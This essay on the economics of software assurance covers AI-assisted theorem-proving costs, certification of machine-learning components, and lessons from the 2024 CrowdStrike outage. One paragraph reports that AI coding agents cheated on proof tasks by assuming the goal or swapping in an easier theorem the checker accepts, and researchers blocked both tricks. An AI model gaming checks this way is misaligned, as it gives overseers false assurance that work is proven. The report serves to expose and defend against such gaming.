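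Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, measured the price of producing proofs with AI. Their system, CoCo-Prover, tries simple automatic rules first and uses AI for what remains. For each of five collections of problems, the table gives the system's best success rate and the average model fee per proof with the cheapest AI model that achieved that rate.

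| Collection | Type of problem | Problems | Proved | Fee per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Single functions | 161 | 100% | $0.62 |
| VERINA | Single functions | 189 | 100% | $0.42 |
| AlgoVeri | Single functions, harder algorithms | 77 | 94% | $0.67 |
| NTP4VC | Conditions from real programs | 300 | 95% | $0.41 |
| Vero | Whole code repositories | 43 | 60% | About $8, from three tasks |

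Proving a single function correct is close to a solved problem and costs less than a dollar. Whole repositories are harder because their parts depend on each other. On Vero, ordinary AI coding agents each finished at most three of the 43 tasks, while CoCo-Prover finished 26. Much of its advantage comes from proving a useful fact once and reusing it. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are probably out of date.

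For CLEVER, AI wrote 161 small pieces of code as well as proving them, and the researchers checked the code by hand before the proving began. But the specifications came with the problems, and none of the five collections tests whether AI can turn a customer's wishes into a correct specification and then into a whole proven program.

The researchers also caught the ordinary coding agents cheating. Some added what they had to prove as an assumption, and others replaced the theorem with an easier one. The checker accepts the second trick because the easier theorem is true. Kan and colleagues blocked both tricks automatically, but their defence works only if someone has specified the right theorem beforehand.

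### What a large proof would cost now

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates the AI fees for proving seL4. The kernel's proof involves about 70,000 goals, or 140,000 including those from earlier versions. At $12.60 a goal, the average reported for the AI prover AxProverBase, the fees would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The saving would be fairly modest, since the 13 person-years come to about $2.9 million.

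However, $12.60 now looks high. Yao and colleagues ran the same prover with a newer model and paid between $0.49 and $1.81 for each function it proved. CoCo-Prover cost an average of $0.41 for each condition it proved from real programs. At that rate, proving all of seL4's goals would cost $29,000 to $57,000. The average leaves out failed attempts. Adding $30, the spending limit per problem, for each of the 15 failures would raise the average to about $2 and the total to between $140,000 and $280,000.

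seL4's goals may be harder than those in the test. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows two reasoning models recognising a theorem from seL4 but misusing the specialised commands that its proofs rely on. The results on Iris suggest that newer models can learn such commands from the surrounding files.

A billing system of 500,000 lines would have 3.5 million goals if it had as many per line as seL4. At 41 cents to $2 each, the fees would be $1.4 million to $7 million, compared with $143 million at the human rate. A national phone company could afford a full proof at that price. But the fees pay only for proving goals that someone has already stated correctly.

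AI can help with cheaper kinds of checking too. *ESBMC* describes a tool that uses a solver to determine whether any input could make a program break a given rule, such as never using invalid memory, within a limited number of steps. If it finds such an input, an AI model can propose a repair and the tool can check the program again. A company could use this on existing code without writing a full specification, but it wouldn't show whether the tariffs were right.

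### The work that remains

Tokeneer's timesheet allows a rough estimate of how far AI could reduce the total. Code, proof, system testing and support software took 49% of the effort. If AI did all of that work, the project would still need 133 of its 260 days. If AI also did the design, 94 days would remain for requirements, specification, management and acceptance. At Tokeneer's rate, the cost of the billing system would fall from $13 million to $6.6 million in the first case and $4.7 million in the second, plus the AI fees.

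Keeping records should also get cheaper, because software can draft the trace data that DO-178C requires and keep it up to date. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Xcert AI, a tool that helps engineers work through certification requirements, was among ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026.

Back-office systems may benefit most from faster re-checking after a change, because their requirements change often. If a new tax rule breaks 200 proofs and an AI system repairs them at five minutes each, the work takes about 17 hours. A company could then keep its evidence current without delaying the change for months. Since delay outweighed labour in most of Boehm's examples, avoiding it could matter more than the lower fees.

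Deciding what the software should do will probably not get cheaper at the same pace. *KerSpecGen*, which uses AI to help write specifications for operating system kernels, describes writing them as the common bottleneck in kernel verification. Experts have to identify the important properties, express them in logic and remove ambiguities. A kernel's purpose is fairly stable, but a billing specification has to reflect contracts, tax law and the marketing department's plans, some of which may contradict each other.

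Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 48% of requirements failures come from misunderstandings of the system's surroundings or changes in them. AI can ask good questions about a specification, but it can't discover from the text that a warehouse has stopped using a certain barcode. A company that lets AI write the Z specification and only skims the result could also miss many omissions, if Barnes is right that engineers find them because writing in Z forces them to think.

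Tests and reviews lack the protection that proof has. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it can misinterpret a requirement the same way in both, and the tests will pass anyway. DO-178C calls for a different person to do the checking for much the same reason. Using a different AI model might provide some independence, although two models with similar training may make the same mistake.

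Someone also has to be responsible for the software. Barnes expects regulators to ask whether a tool is trustworthy whenever a developer relies on its output as evidence, and a customer with a wrong bill needs a company to complain to. AI could make it harder to take this responsibility, because a manager who signs off on a program that no employee has read is relying entirely on the specification and the checker.

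AI makes careless software cheaper to develop too, so it doesn't necessarily make careful work more attractive. If ordinary coding becomes almost free while specification stays expensive, careful software will cost more relative to careless software than it does now. It is better to compare the cost of assurance with the losses it prevents. A failed billing system still wastes as many of its customers' hours as before, so each fall in the cost of assurance makes it worth buying for more systems.

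### More code and cheaper attacks

When code gets cheaper, companies will probably want more of it. At SAWCS's excellent rate of 0.05 defects per thousand lines, a system of 500,000 lines has 25 defects. If AI makes it easy to write 5 million lines, the system will have 250. With AI, every company will also be tempted to customise its billing program instead of accepting a standard one. Fewer customers would share the cost of each line, which would undo some of the saving.

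AI also makes it cheaper to find flaws that an attacker can use. People have already found defects in Tokeneer, partly by running better tools on code that its developers had considered free of them. A program's owner can use such tools before release, but an attacker can keep using newer ones afterwards and needs only one flaw. Old back-office programs that nobody has examined for years are the most exposed.

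This strengthens the case for proof over testing. A test suite that was good enough against the attackers of 2020 may not be good enough now, but a proof that no input can make a program read the wrong memory still holds when attackers get better at searching. The proof protects only against the errors it rules out, and it depends on the compiler and the hardware working as assumed.

### AI inside the certified system

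Engineers can inspect ordinary code that AI helped to write and trace it to requirements. A machine-learning component is harder to trace because training examples set the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and no single number corresponds to a written requirement. Measuring code coverage is also of little use. Most neural networks do the same sequence of arithmetic for every input, so one test may run all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

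Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that a joint report by two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, found existing aviation standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. The two bodies set up a committee in 2019 to write a new standard for developing and assuring aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

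The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gave the third quarter of 2026, after a public consultation produced extensive comments. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

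European regulation is at a similar stage. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, and Ryan reported in September 2026 that it had not yet responded to the comments it received. The proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

An airport that wants a neural network to read damaged baggage tags therefore has no finished aviation standard to copy. It can still limit the harm from misread tags by adding a small, ordinary program that compares each reading with the list of bags checked in that day and sends any mismatch to a person. Engineers could specify that program and prove it correct using the usual methods.

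## Cheaper protection and assurance matched to consequence

A small program that checks doubtful baggage tags doesn't stop a neural network from misreading them, but it does stop a misread tag from sending a bag to the wrong city. A company can cut most back-office losses in a similar way, by limiting how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts, without aircraft-grade evidence about the software that fails. As a rough formula:

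yearly loss = failures per year × share of the business affected × hours each failure lasts × loss per hour

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Google engineers, treats the first three factors as things a company can trade against each other. Assurance mainly affects the first, how often failures happen. Suppose a check-in system fails four times a year, each failure stops every desk for ten hours, and an hour without check-in costs $10,000. The yearly loss is $400,000. If each failure stopped only a fifth of the desks and lasted an hour, the loss would be $8,000. To match that by prevention alone, the company would have to cut failures to one every twelve and a half years.

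Aircraft designers also limit failures this way. *Lessons from the CrowdStrike Meltdown* (Wong, 2024) quotes Captain Sully Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, as saying, "Our systems should be designed more like airplanes." He was recommending backups for critical functions and people who can take over, not DO-178C paperwork.

### Staged release

CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024. If the company had released it in stages, the damage would have depended on when it noticed the fault:

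| Share of machines reached | Machines crashed | Machines spared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85,000 | 8,415,000 |
| 10% | 850,000 | 7,650,000 |
| 100% | 8,500,000 | 0 |

If losses had fallen in proportion, stopping at 1% would have cut the Fortune 500's estimated loss from $5.4 billion to $54 million. The loss might have been even smaller, because an airline with one check-in desk in a hundred out of service can use the other 99.

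The first group to receive an update has to resemble the rest. *The biggest-ever global outage* gives an example plan that starts with 10% of users in New Zealand, covers the whole country and then expands worldwide in four steps. Starting in a small country limits the damage, but it can't reveal a fault that occurs only with Japanese text or on a computer not sold there. A random 1% of the 8.5 million machines would include about 85 of any model with 8,500 users. David Weston of Microsoft told CRN that releasing in stages prevents "false assumptions" about location and hardware.

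Staging takes effort to set up and slows every release, and Gergely considers it overkill for experimental products or those with few users. CrowdStrike left it out for a different reason. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes files of this kind as "configuration data", not code. Gergely advises treating configuration like code, since either can stop a machine.

A billing company that keeps its tariffs in a table could easily make the same mistake. A wrong tariff doesn't crash anything, so the company would need another warning sign, such as bills that differ sharply from the previous month's. It can't try a new tax rate on 1% of its customers if the law applies the rate to everyone on the same day, but it can calculate every bill with the new table and compare the results before sending any.

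### The risk of waiting

Staging an update still leaves the machines waiting for it unprotected against the newest attacks. Nolan (2024), in *Consequences of Compliance*, accepts this but argues that severe faults usually show within minutes, so even a short delay makes updates much more reliable. Subtle faults, however, can take many hours to appear.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that an update crashes the machines that receive it, and C the cost of each crash. Let r be the chance per hour that an attacker breaks into a waiting machine that the update would have protected, and A the cost of each break-in. A delay of h hours pays when:

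p × C > h × r × A

Suppose the attacker reaches one waiting machine in a million each hour, and a break-in costs 100 times as much as a crash. A one-hour delay is then worthwhile if more than one update in 10,000 is fatal. A company that sends out ten files a day sends 10,000 in under three years, so two fatal files in that time would justify the delay. During a fast-spreading attack, the attacker might reach machines at a thousand times that rate. The delay would then be worthwhile only if more than one update in ten was fatal, so the company should release at once.

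CrowdStrike now lets customers choose where and when to install these files. A hospital could update its office computers immediately and its wards a few hours later. But if every customer waits for the others to install a file first, nobody discovers its faults, so the supplier still needs a first group of its own.

### Rollback and isolation

Automatic rollback returns a system to its previous version when the new one fails. Treynor and colleagues recommend it because a system with a strict availability target may exceed its yearly downtime allowance before a person can diagnose the problem.

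The computers that crashed in July 2024 couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix, so the recovery method has to be on the machine itself. For example, a program can record which file it is about to open and, if it crashes, go back to the older file when it restarts. According to Nolan, the internet company Akamai had a similar problem about 20 years earlier and solved it with a technique it called crash rejection.

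Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a related feature, quick machine recovery. A computer that repeatedly fails to start enters a recovery mode in which Microsoft can send it a fix. Microsoft turns the feature on by default in the home edition of Windows but lets IT staff at businesses decide whether to use it.

Rollback restores the old version of a program but doesn't reverse what the new version has done. A billing company might restore last week's version in minutes and still have to correct a million invoices. It may not be able to roll back if the new version has converted its records to a format that the old one can't read.

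Isolation keeps a fault in one part of a system from stopping the others. Microsoft is developing a way for security products to run outside the innermost part of Windows, so that a crash would stop the security product but not the computer. CrowdStrike agrees with the aim but says much work remains. Running in the innermost part lets its program monitor file changes, block attacks as they happen and start before most malicious software does.

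The owner must also decide whether a computer should keep working after its protection stops. An airport would probably want its departure boards to keep running, while a bank might prefer to shut down a computer that makes payments.

A company can also divide its customers among separate copies of a system, so that one failure affects only some of them. Treynor and colleagues point out that separate regions can't share spare capacity, so the company has to buy more of it.

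### Backups, paper and deliberate failures

If one copy of a system is unavailable 0.1% of the time, three independent copies are all unavailable together for:

0.001³ = 10⁻⁹ of the time

That is about three hundredths of a second a year. But if one bad update stops all three copies for nine hours once a year, availability falls back to about 99.9%, no better than a single copy, though the company has paid for three. Treynor and colleagues warn that copies are never fully independent, and that two different systems close together may be safer than the same system in two distant places.

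Delta had this problem in July 2024. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that 60% of the airline's most important applications, including their backups, relied on Windows. A backup that used a different operating system and security product would probably have kept working, but staff would have had to learn and maintain two systems. Nolan accepts that this may not make sense for every organisation, but asks whether all the hospitals in a region should use the same software, because they can't help each other if it fails.

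Paper is the most independent backup. Ryanair boarded passengers from paper lists during the outage. Nolan recommends realistic drills, which train staff and reveal gaps in the plan, such as outdated printouts. The drills take staff time, and paper is slow. If a desk can check in 30 passengers an hour by computer but only ten by hand, two thirds of the passengers are still waiting at the end of a busy hour. Manual work therefore best suits short failures, and a company that has cut its staff to the minimum may not have enough people for it.

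A company can test whether these measures work by deliberately disconnecting a database or a server, at a time its engineers choose, and seeing whether the backup takes over. The test may cause a real outage, so it is sensible to begin with one desk or one baggage belt.

Such tests reveal only the failures someone thought to cause. CrowdStrike's testing already included deliberate faults and random inputs, but the automated tests for the new feature used 12 fixed cases, which all accepted any value in the field that later caused the crash. The program had also passed Microsoft's certification tests, but these used the data files that existed at the time, so they gave little assurance about a file CrowdStrike wrote months later. A billing company would have the same gap if it assured its program without checking every kind of value its tariff table might hold.

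### How American and Delta recovered

The faulty file disrupted American, United and Delta on the same night, but they recovered at very different speeds.

| | American | United | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely back to normal | The same evening | After three days | After five days |
| Flights cancelled | About 450 in two days | More than 1,400 | About 7,000 |

The American figure comes from CIO Dive (2024). The United figure comes from Travel Weekly, though a later report on United's lawsuit put the number above 1,600. At the earlier rough estimate of $71,000 a flight, American's cancellations would have cost about $32 million, compared with Delta's $500 million.

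Delta's result looks even worse given that it is smaller than American. American manages more than 6,000 flights a day, according to Bloomberg's *American Airlines Is Ready for the Next CrowdStrike-Scale Outage* (2024), so it cancelled less than 8% of one day's flights. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta's 1,160 cancellations on the Monday were almost 30% of its flights that day, which implies about 3,900 flights a day, so Delta lost the equivalent of nearly two full days of flights. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because Delta's total includes regional flights and American's may not.

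The head of American's operations centre near Dallas got a call at about 12:30 a.m. If that was Dallas time, CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file three minutes earlier, based on the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then, nothing American did could have prevented the computer crashes. Its executives told investors that they assembled a team within an hour of the outage, and that the airline completed nearly 99% of its flights on Saturday (American Airlines (2024)).

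Crew tracking seems to have made much of the difference. An airline can't restart its schedule unless it knows where its pilots and cabin crew are. American's chief executive said the airline had acted early to avoid losing track of its crews and had other ways to contact them. Delta's crew-tracking program received more changes than it could process, so the airline was still cancelling flights after many of its computers had restarted. Delta reported during the recovery that it had cleared 75% of the program's backlog in 36 hours. A test that fed the program several days' worth of changes at once might have revealed the weakness.

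The airlines also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much good preparation helped. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers, while United restarted 26,000 computers by hand. American has explained its recovery only in general terms and may simply have had less to repair. American also had recent practice with bad weather and had made operations technology a priority after a scheduling failure at Southwest in December 2022. Daniel Stecher, whose company sells airline software, told Travel Weekly that the experience of the staff on shift that night could also matter.

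Southwest and Alaska cancelled relatively few flights. Fortune (2024) reported that neither used CrowdStrike. Their choice of supplier protected them from this fault, but it might have exposed them to a different one.

Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage* argues that airlines could have done little to prevent the outage but largely controlled their own recovery. That is fair to the airlines, but CrowdStrike could have spared most of them the recovery with a staged release. The results for American and Delta suggest that preparation can matter as much to an airline as software quality once a shared fault has struck.

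### Error budgets

A company also has to decide how much reliability is enough. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, starts from the view that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost all of them. Customers reach a service through phones and networks that fail too, so someone with a 99% reliable phone can't tell whether the service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Treynor and colleagues make exceptions for antilock brakes and pacemakers.

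Engineers describe availability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines. Google's example is a service with revenue of $1 million. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.09% to its availability:

$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

If that revenue is for a year, the improvement is worth $900 a year. The same calculation gives the other steps:

| Availability | Downtime per year | Revenue lost per year | Value of the last step |
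|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | $10,000 | |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | $100 | $900 |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes | $10 | $90 |

Each extra nine of availability is worth a tenth as much as the one before, and Google says an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. The best availability target therefore depends heavily on revenue. For a business that earns $10 billion a year, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $9 million a year.

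The calculation assumes that every minute of downtime loses the same revenue. A phone company may lose less, because customers who can't pay a bill today will pay it tomorrow. An airline may lose more, because a short failure can disrupt its flights for days. The $900 also leaves out other people's losses. If outsiders lose three dollars for every dollar the owner loses, the improvement is worth $3,600 a year.

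An error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. A service with a target of 99.999% may fail 0.001% of its requests in a quarter. A fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail uses a fifth of the budget. Developers may keep releasing new features while some budget remains. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the failures.

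The budget gives developers a reason to test carefully, since a bad release can delay their next one. It also settles many arguments between people who want new features and people who keep the service running. Google admits the budget works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a release.

The method suits signs and check-in better than billing. A billing system can have perfect availability, answering every request, and still charge the wrong tax. Its owner would need a second budget for accuracy, such as a limit on the share of invoices that may disagree with an independent calculation. Some errors are also worse than an outage. If a fault showed one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider shutting the service down while its engineers investigated.

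### Grading business systems

Because the FAA's scale leaves out lost money and time, a business needs a different one to grade its systems by consequence. A useful scale would consider whether money can repair the harm and whether the person harmed can notice the mistake and challenge it. Three systems might come out like this:

| System | Worst likely result | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
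| Departure board | Missed flights and confusion, which staff can reduce by calling out gates | Staged release, and a screen that goes blank when its data are old |
| Baggage routing | Thousands of late bags, most of which the airline can return or pay for | The same, plus an independent backup, failure tests and rehearsed manual sorting |
| Ledger used to prosecute people | Prison, bankruptcy or suicide | Traceable requirements, independent checking, proof of the core functions and fault records open to the defence |

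The grade of assurance a system needs depends on how people use it as well as on what the program does. If an airport also shows evacuation instructions on its departure boards, the boards need a higher grade. When the Post Office began prosecuting sub-postmasters on evidence from Horizon, the system needed a higher grade, even if nobody had changed its code. The Post Office could have lowered the grade again by treating each shortfall as a reason to investigate instead of as proof of theft. Changing how people use a system may be much cheaper than improving its software.

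Containment does little to protect a system like Horizon. When it recorded one transfer four times, no computer crashed and no backup took over. A staged release to 1% of branches would have revealed the fault only if the Post Office had believed the people who reported it. Such a ledger needs evidence that its records are right. In the earlier example, level A evidence for 10,000 lines of ledger code cost about $2 million. For Horizon, those lines would have had to include the code that records each transaction as well as the code that does the arithmetic.

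### Shared components

A shared component needs the grade of the most serious system it can stop. Suppose a departure board and an emergency call centre use the same security program. A fault in that program can stop the call centre, however carefully engineers wrote the call-handling software, so the supplier has to build the program to the call centre's grade.

The requirement is stricter still when a system depends on several components. Treynor and colleagues consider a service with a target of 99.99%, or 53 minutes of downtime a year, that can't work without five other components. If each of those only just met the same target, they could stop the service for a total of 263 minutes a year. Google's rule of thumb is therefore that each critical component needs one more nine than the service it supports, which here means 99.999%. The five components could then cause 26 minutes of downtime,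 leaving about half the service's allowance for its own failures.

Isolation reduces how much of those 27 minutes each failure uses, which gives engineers longer to repair it. In the same example, the service has four failures of its own a year, one complete and three that each affect a fifth of it. Together they count as 1.6 complete failures, so the engineers have about 17 minutes to detect and repair each one. If all four were complete failures, the engineers would have less than seven minutes for each.

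Engineers can avoid raising a component's grade by making it less critical, so that the call centre keeps working without it. A supplier can also sell more than one grade. Google runs its Bigtable database on two kinds of computer cluster, one for services that need quick and reliable answers and one for work that can wait. The second may cost as little as 10% to 50% of the first. A security company could similarly offer hospitals updates that are tested more thoroughly, although the hospitals would have to accept later protection.

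Owners often give a component too low a grade because they can't see everything that depends on it. *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017) observes that one online service may depend on dozens of underlying systems, some of which depend on each other. A component's supplier may not know that an emergency service uses it, and the service may not know that the component can stop its computers. Google finds that its consumer products usually have a manager who can set a reliability target, but that shared storage and similar services rarely do.

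People can also misjudge how much a component's failure would matter if they go by its size or description. A data file looks less dangerous than a new version of a program, and a router looks less important than a radar. Disconnecting the component in a controlled test is a better guide, although an owner can hardly do that to every system at once.

### Who should set the grade

The owner knows the system best and can change its grade when the business starts using it differently. Letting the owner set the grade is probably enough for a departure board. But the owner has a reason to choose a low grade when most of the losses fall on other people, and the Post Office misjudged how much evidence its own prosecutions needed.

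An insurer has money at stake and can compare many customers, so it could charge more to an airline whose backups use the same software as its main systems. In practice, insurers may focus on claims after a failure, as in Homesite's dispute with United. A policy that covers an airline's lost revenue also gives the insurer little reason to care about the hours passengers lose.

The owner of a platform can act faster than either. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, watch for problems and test how they respond to incidents. CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards. However, Microsoft sells security products in competition with some of these companies, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging how much reliability they should pay for. According to Gergely, it has also said that a 2009 understanding with the European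 Commission obliges it to give them the same access to Windows as its own products have.

A regulator can take into account losses that the others ignore, but detailed rules can make systems more fragile. Nolan argues that security regulations gave CrowdStrike and a few competitors a captive market, because buying a standard product is an easy way to satisfy an inspector. Dividing a network into separate zones may protect an organisation better, but it is harder to document. As more organisations buy the same product, it becomes a shared component that nobody has graded.

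Regulators can also judge results instead of methods. According to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*, the US Department of Transportation found that Delta had given prompt refunds, adequate help with baggage and appropriate assistance to disabled passengers. The department assessed how Delta treated its customers, not how it had designed its crew tracking. Its findings came almost two years after the outage, too late to prevent the cancellations.

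A workable arrangement would resemble aviation's, in which the manufacturer proposes a class for each failure and the regulator can reject it. Owners would grade ordinary systems themselves, and a regulator would review only systems that could seriously harm outsiders, along with the shared components those systems depend on. The regulator could set the longest acceptable interruption and require a yearly test showing that the organisation can stay within it. An airport might pass with paper lists, a second system or better software, whichever costs it least.
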